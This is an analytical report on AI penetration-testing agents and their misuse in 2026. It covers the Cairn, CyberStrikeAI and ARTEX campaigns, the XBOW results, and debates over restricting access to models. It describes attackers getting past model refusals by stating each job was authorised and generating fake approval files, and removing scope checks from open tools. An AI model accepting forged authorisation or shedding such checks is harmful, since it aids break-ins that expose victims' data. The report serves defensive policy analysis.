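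XBOW's harness is clearly not the only capable one, however. Resecurity cites a 2026 study by Zeeshan Sultan in which PentestGPT, a free tool, solved 101 of the 104 challenges that XBOW had commissioned in 2024. XBOW's own agent had solved 85% at the time. The comparison favors PentestGPT, because models had improved in the meantime and the challenges had become public, so the answers may have been in the training data. Resecurity also cites an audit in which 39 of the challenges no longer built on a clean system.

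Free tools can have scope controls too. One called T3MP3ST refuses to contact public hosts outside the target the user has set, but its code is open, and Resecurity points out that an attacker can remove the check. XBOW's customers can't remove checks from a service XBOW runs, so an attacker probably gains little from XBOW as long as the company keeps control of its agent. That is a good reason to worry more about free tools, but it doesn't make XBOW's agent any less capable of attack. This argument also doesn't fit easily with de Moor's claim that most of the "magic" is in what XBOW adds to the models.

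### Does finding a flaw protect anyone before it is fixed?

A pentest makes a system's owner safer only when the owner fixes the flaw or blocks access to it. Until then, a report with a working exploit is also useful to anyone who steals it, and Ciccone counts security test results among the most sensitive data an organisation holds. Aubakirova gives an example of a warning that did no good. Evan Hosinski, a tester, warned a client that strangers could get at patients' records by brute force, using a weakness in another company's PDF service. The client didn't believe a real attacker would do this, but a public breach a few months later happened in just that way.

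Firefox is the most encouraging case. Happe and colleagues recount that its maker, Mozilla, reported 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. They attribute 271 fixes in Firefox 150 alone to Anthropic's Mythos. Because Mozilla counted fixes rather than just findings, these numbers are good evidence that AI can help defenders. Mozilla also controls the code and can send the fixes to its users.

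Historically, about 15% of the security reports curl received were valid. In 2025 that share fell to 5%, while the number of reports reached a record. Most of the bad ones were obvious AI inventions. The project stopped paying for reports in early 2026. The reports then improved so much that maintainers were "spending multiple hours a day looking at good bug reports", according to Stenberg. A validator like XBOW's could have filtered out many of the bad reports, but maintainers would still have to review the good ones and fix each real flaw.

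Happe and colleagues report that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview could find thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic was counting discoveries, whereas Mozilla counted repairs. A maintainer still has to check each flaw and write a fix, so the number of discoveries alone doesn't show how much safer users have become.

XBOW's paying customers are better placed than these maintainers because they asked for the test and can usually change the software. But even organisations that invite reports can be slow to act on them. When XBOW published its HackerOne figures, programmes had resolved less than a third of the reports they had accepted from it. Aubakirova argues for continuous testing by citing a Verizon report in which more than two-thirds of breaches involved flaws left unpatched for over 90 days. That finding is at least as good an argument for faster repairs.

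AI may also help fix vulnerabilities. In the Schneier on Security essay, Schneier, Adkins and Evron speculate that organisations will use agents to write their own patches, even for software they bought, instead of waiting for the vendor. It's unclear who would be liable if a patch broke something.

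## Have attackers used AI pentesting tools, and can restricting access stop them?

Attackers have used free AI pentesting tools in real break-ins, and by the autumn of 2026 they were doing so on a large scale. The first warnings came in September 2025, when the security firm Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were discussing HexStrike-AI, a free framework that connects language models to existing hacking tools, as a fast way to exploit new flaws in Citrix network devices. The same month another firm, Straiker, drew attention to Villager, a Chinese AI pentesting tool that users had downloaded more than 10,000 times in two months. Neither firm established that anyone had used these tools to break into a company, since forum posts can be boasts and the download count includes curious researchers.

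### The Cairn break-ins

The best-documented case involves Cairn, a free, open-source program. *Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026) describes it as a general problem-solving engine that people happen to use for pentesting. The user gives it a starting point and a goal. Its agents then post what they discover on a shared board and decide what to try next. If the starting point is a company's website and the goal is to take control of it, Cairn works as an autonomous attacker.

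In September 2026, the security firm Gambit Security reported that criminals attacking online marketplaces had used Cairn. Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, then searched for Cairn web dashboards, which many users had left on the open internet without a password. He found more than 20 that were probably being used for attacks. They exposed the attackers' targets and instructions, as well as the passwords and keys the agents had collected from victims.

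One Chinese-speaking hacker broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, including Deere, SharkNinja and Cummins, according to Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026). Fagerland did not name the victims, so Reuters identified them from the hacker's Cairn activity. The campaign began on 25 September and tried more than 1,200 sites, mostly online stores, according to EconoTimes' summary of the findings, *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026). Each success cost about $50 in AI fees.

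Roughly one attempt in twelve succeeded. At $50 per success, the campaign cost about $4 per site tried, so failures cost the attacker very little. A pentester with the same success rate would soon lose customers, which fits XBOW's distinction between testers and intruders.

Reuters wrote that the hacker did almost none of the work, which is true of the break-ins but less true of the preparation. One typical task that Fagerland translated came with a note that the targets were real shops in four countries, with traffic in a set range, and that software had already confirmed they would accept an order. Somebody had designed that selection process, much as XBOW's staff built software to choose targets for the HackerOne campaign.

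The extent of the harm is also unclear. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, and Deere said it had taken remedial action. Fagerland thinks the aim was to keep access to shops and payment systems and make money from it later. He attributes 14 dashboards and more than 1,100 attack projects to the most active Chinese-language cluster, which appears to be the same operation. He sometimes calls it a group, so the "one hacker" may be several people.

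This hacker was not the only one. Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* that at least three sets of attackers had been abusing Cairn. That count includes only attackers who left their dashboards unsecured. Fagerland saw no obvious state-sponsored activity, but supposed that state-sponsored hackers would know how to secure a dashboard.

### Espionage, and the attacks on Japan

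Spies were probably using Cairn as well. Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, traced 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026, and found that the attackers gained access to or took data from ten of them. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the targets included semiconductor suppliers, defence-policy bodies and human rights groups. Unit 42 has moderate confidence that the purpose was intelligence collection linked to China. At a US teachers' union, the attackers' logs recorded access to more than a million member records.

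The attackers compromised about half of these targets, a much higher share than in the campaign against online stores. They put more effort into each one. Some operations ran for over 50 hours, the attackers tried a stronger model on targets that had resisted a weaker one, and they had gathered group passwords beforehand for at least one company. The flaws they exploited were familiar, such as weak passwords and old unpatched bugs. Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks one operator could run but not their sophistication.

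The attackers in this campaign used two DeepSeek models and Zhipu's GLM 5.2, the open-weight model that had also done well in XBOW's tests. They told the models that every job was authorised security testing, and each operation generated a file stating that the client had approved it. None of the models refused. A model can't verify an authorisation just by reading it, so whoever supplies the model or the tool has to check that it's genuine.

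Google and its incident-response unit, Mandiant, also observed Cairn and PentAGI, another open-source framework, in activity aimed at a US aerospace organisation and at organisations across Asia, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Otto doesn't report the outcome. The attack in the headline used a system that Google's researchers named "exploit_agent", which studies software patches, works out what flaw each one fixes and attacks sites that haven't installed it. Google's findings don't indicate that anyone sold or released this system as a pentesting product, so it is evidence about autonomous attacks in general rather than about the misuse of pentesting tools.

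Japan has had the most reported activity. TrendAI, the business security arm of Trend Micro, examined three servers that attackers had left exposed. On one, the attackers had used an open-source tool called CyberStrikeAI to divide the work among 44 agents. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that they targeted at least 19 identifiable organisations in a short period of October, 16 or more of them in Japan. For each one, the tool produced a report in a standard format with an index of evidence, so the attackers received much the same document a paying customer would. TrendAI says these organisations underwent "validation activity", which means the agents tested them for flaws but did not necessarily breach all 19.

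AI did less on the other two servers. One attacker used a language model to plan and to write tools, and the other used one only to write tools and scripts. TrendAI found no evidence that the three cases had a common operator and does not know which models the attackers used. Counts of "AI attacks" that combine these cases would exaggerate how much of the activity is autonomous.

Another tool, ARTEX, was found on servers used to attack Japanese companies, and eight companies in Japan had disclosed breaches by late October, according to eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026). A Japanese-led investigation then found about 1,000 servers that attackers had probably used for AI-driven attacks since October, most of them hosting tools like ARTEX, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks*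 (2026). This figure doesn't measure the number of victims, or even of attackers, since the operation that Fagerland followed had 14 dashboards of its own. It is better evidence that these tools have spread than of how much damage they have done.

### Free tools and hosted services

Cairn, PentAGI and CyberStrikeAI were all free to download. XBOW sells a service that it hosts and controls, and no public report up to early December 2026 appears to describe criminals using XBOW, Horizon3.ai or any other hosted pentesting service to attack a third party. The nearest case is a paid edition of ARTEX. According to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026), the FBI says the paid edition remained in use after the tool's developer withdrew ARTEX in October. Selling copies of a program does not give the seller the control that a hosting company has.

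The lack of reported misuse of hosted services is encouraging, but it's weaker evidence than it seems that restricting access works. Researchers found many of these campaigns because attackers had left their own servers open. Misuse of XBOW would leave traces mainly in XBOW's logs, so outsiders might never learn of it unless the company noticed and chose to publish. Criminals also have little reason to use a service that keeps records when a free tool will do.

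Cobalt Strike, an older commercial tool for imitating an intruder, is a less reassuring example. Its maker sold it only to customers it had vetted, but criminals obtained cracked copies and ransomware gangs used them for years. The program ran on customers' own machines, so one leaked copy was enough to give criminals access. The maker, Fortra, worked with Microsoft and the police to take down servers running unauthorized copies, and in March 2025 it reported that the number of those copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. Restricting a tool after it leaks can therefore help, though in this case it took a long campaign.

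CyberStrikeAI will test whether the owner of an open-source tool can do the same. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, acquired it in late September 2026 and withdrew the open version at the end of November because of the attacks. *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that users had already made more than 1,300 copies on GitHub by then, and that independent copies remain available. The project's front page had a notice telling users to test only systems they owned or had permission to test, but such a notice doesn't stop someone who intends to break the law.

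Withdrawing a tool ends its official updates and makes it harder for beginners to find. But much of an agent's skill comes from its model, so an attacker can improve an abandoned copy by connecting it to a newer model. The copies may also be dangerous to honest users. YAC News mentions one copy of ARTEX that contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for whoever had altered it.

### Who should get the strongest models?

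If nobody can recall the tools, access can be restricted only through the models they use. Anthropic and OpenAI made different choices about such restrictions in April 2026.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, so that maintainers of widely used software could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which XBOW rated about as good as Mythos Preview at offensive work, in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. It planned to let other companies' software use the model later, with stronger safeguards.

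XBOW took OpenAI's side the same day. Waisman and de Moor compared Glasswing to vendor-sec, a private mailing list on which software makers and a few trusted researchers shared unfixed flaws around 2000. Flaws leaked from the list, which left everyone outside it exposed without knowing. They expect the same to happen with AI, because others will rediscover or copy any capability that one company holds back, while a regional hospital or a firm with a part-time security lead gets no access. They would rather give many people access, verify users' identities and keep records. They compare this to gun licensing, where owners are registered and answer for how they use their weapons.

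The comparison with vendor-sec only partly works. Once someone forwards an email describing an unfixed flaw, the information can't be taken back. A hosted model stays on the developer's computers, and the developer can close a misused or stolen account. Rediscovery is a better argument because it doesn't depend on a leak.

Their point about small organisations is stronger than it first appears, because the attackers in Unit 42's cases mostly got in through weak passwords, exposed cloud services and missing patches. A hospital may benefit from Glasswing without joining it, since it runs software that the members repair, but Microsoft can't fix the hospital's passwords, and somebody has to test the hospital's own systems. XBOW wants to sell that testing. It announced in the same post that it was partnering with OpenAI and would offer GPT-5.5 to its customers as soon as it could. It had also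 tested Mythos Preview early at Anthropic's invitation, so it had some access itself to the group it was criticising.

The post is inconsistent about how open GPT-5.5 was. It praises OpenAI for making the model "open to everyone in ChatGPT and Codex", but later says that "every user is a registered company". Both can't be true, since ChatGPT has many private subscribers. The gun-licence comparison depends on this difference, because a licensing authority investigates applicants and rejects some, whereas an ordinary subscription mostly establishes that a payment went through.

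OpenAI separates the two kinds of user through Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme it introduced in February 2026. People who verify their identity get a model that refuses fewer security tasks. In April, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to be more permissive, for users who had passed further checks. The scheme still forbids unauthorised testing. It is closer to a licence than what XBOW described, and it isn't open to "everyone".

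Happe and colleagues also want know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a provider verifies who a customer is before granting access, along with closed weights and tighter access to the most capable models. The two sides agree on checking users but disagree about how many should pass and whether developers should publish models at all.

KYC doesn't identify an attacker who uses a stolen account, because the provider's records show the rightful owner. The logs would still help investigators, and the provider could cut off the account, but the registered user would be another victim. In one of the Japanese cases, the attacker who used a language model as an assistant was also breaking into AI services to get computing capacity cheaply, according to The Hacker News. KYC also doesn't establish whether a customer owns the target, so a pentesting company needs to check both identity and ownership.

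### What open-weight models change

Both approaches assume that a company controls the user's access to the model, which may not be true of an open-weight model. Closing an account doesn't affect a private copy, and the copy's owner can retrain it to remove refusals.

A developer can still try to make the model worse at hacking before publishing it. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from the training data. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the model still scored 81% on a hacking test. The score makes sense if hacking draws largely on general skill at programming and at long tasks, which no developer wants to remove. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

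That result counts against Glasswing as a lasting barrier, and XBOW was right that exclusive access would not last long. But it counts at least as much against XBOW's alternative of registering users and logging their activity, which deters only people who need a registered service. The attackers Unit 42 described got what they wanted from GLM and DeepSeek models, and neither policy would have prevented the documented Cairn espionage.

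There is still a case for temporarily holding back the strongest models. Kimi's score on one test does not show that it could get through a well-defended network, and most of the break-ins described here relied on easy flaws. If closed models stay some months ahead on hard targets, limiting their release gives defenders those months. The benefit depends on how many flaws they repair in that time. Mozilla's surge of Firefox fixes shows that a well-organised project can use a head start. But the time is short, and attackers now study the repairs too. After the developers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, though Otto reports that most did not work.

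### An earlier attempt at control

An earlier attempt by governments to restrict hacking tools caused trouble for defenders. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 states to coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software", after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. The new rules covered the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

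Security researchers objected that this described much of their own work. An exploit written to prove a flaw is technically similar to one written for spying. A researcher might need an export licence before sending the details to a software maker abroad, and the delay would have kept users exposed for longer. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rules in 2015, companies and researchers sent hundreds of comments, most hostile, and the department went back to renegotiate. That same year, HP withdrew its support from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications.

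In December 2017, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement narrowed their export controls on intrusion software. The controls had covered software for operating intrusion software or communicating with it, and the members replaced that wording with "command and control". Software for creating or delivering intrusion software stayed under control. The members also exempted technology exchanged for reporting vulnerabilities or responding to attacks. These exemptions depend on what the exporter is doing because the code alone doesn't show whether a defender or a spy is using it, a problem that would also affect rules for pentesting agents.

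Export controls would also have trouble restricting the tools in the 2026 cases. Wassenaar's controls exempt software that is already in the public domain, so a similar rule could burden a company like XBOW without restricting free downloads. China, home to ThreatBook, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot, is not a Wassenaar member.
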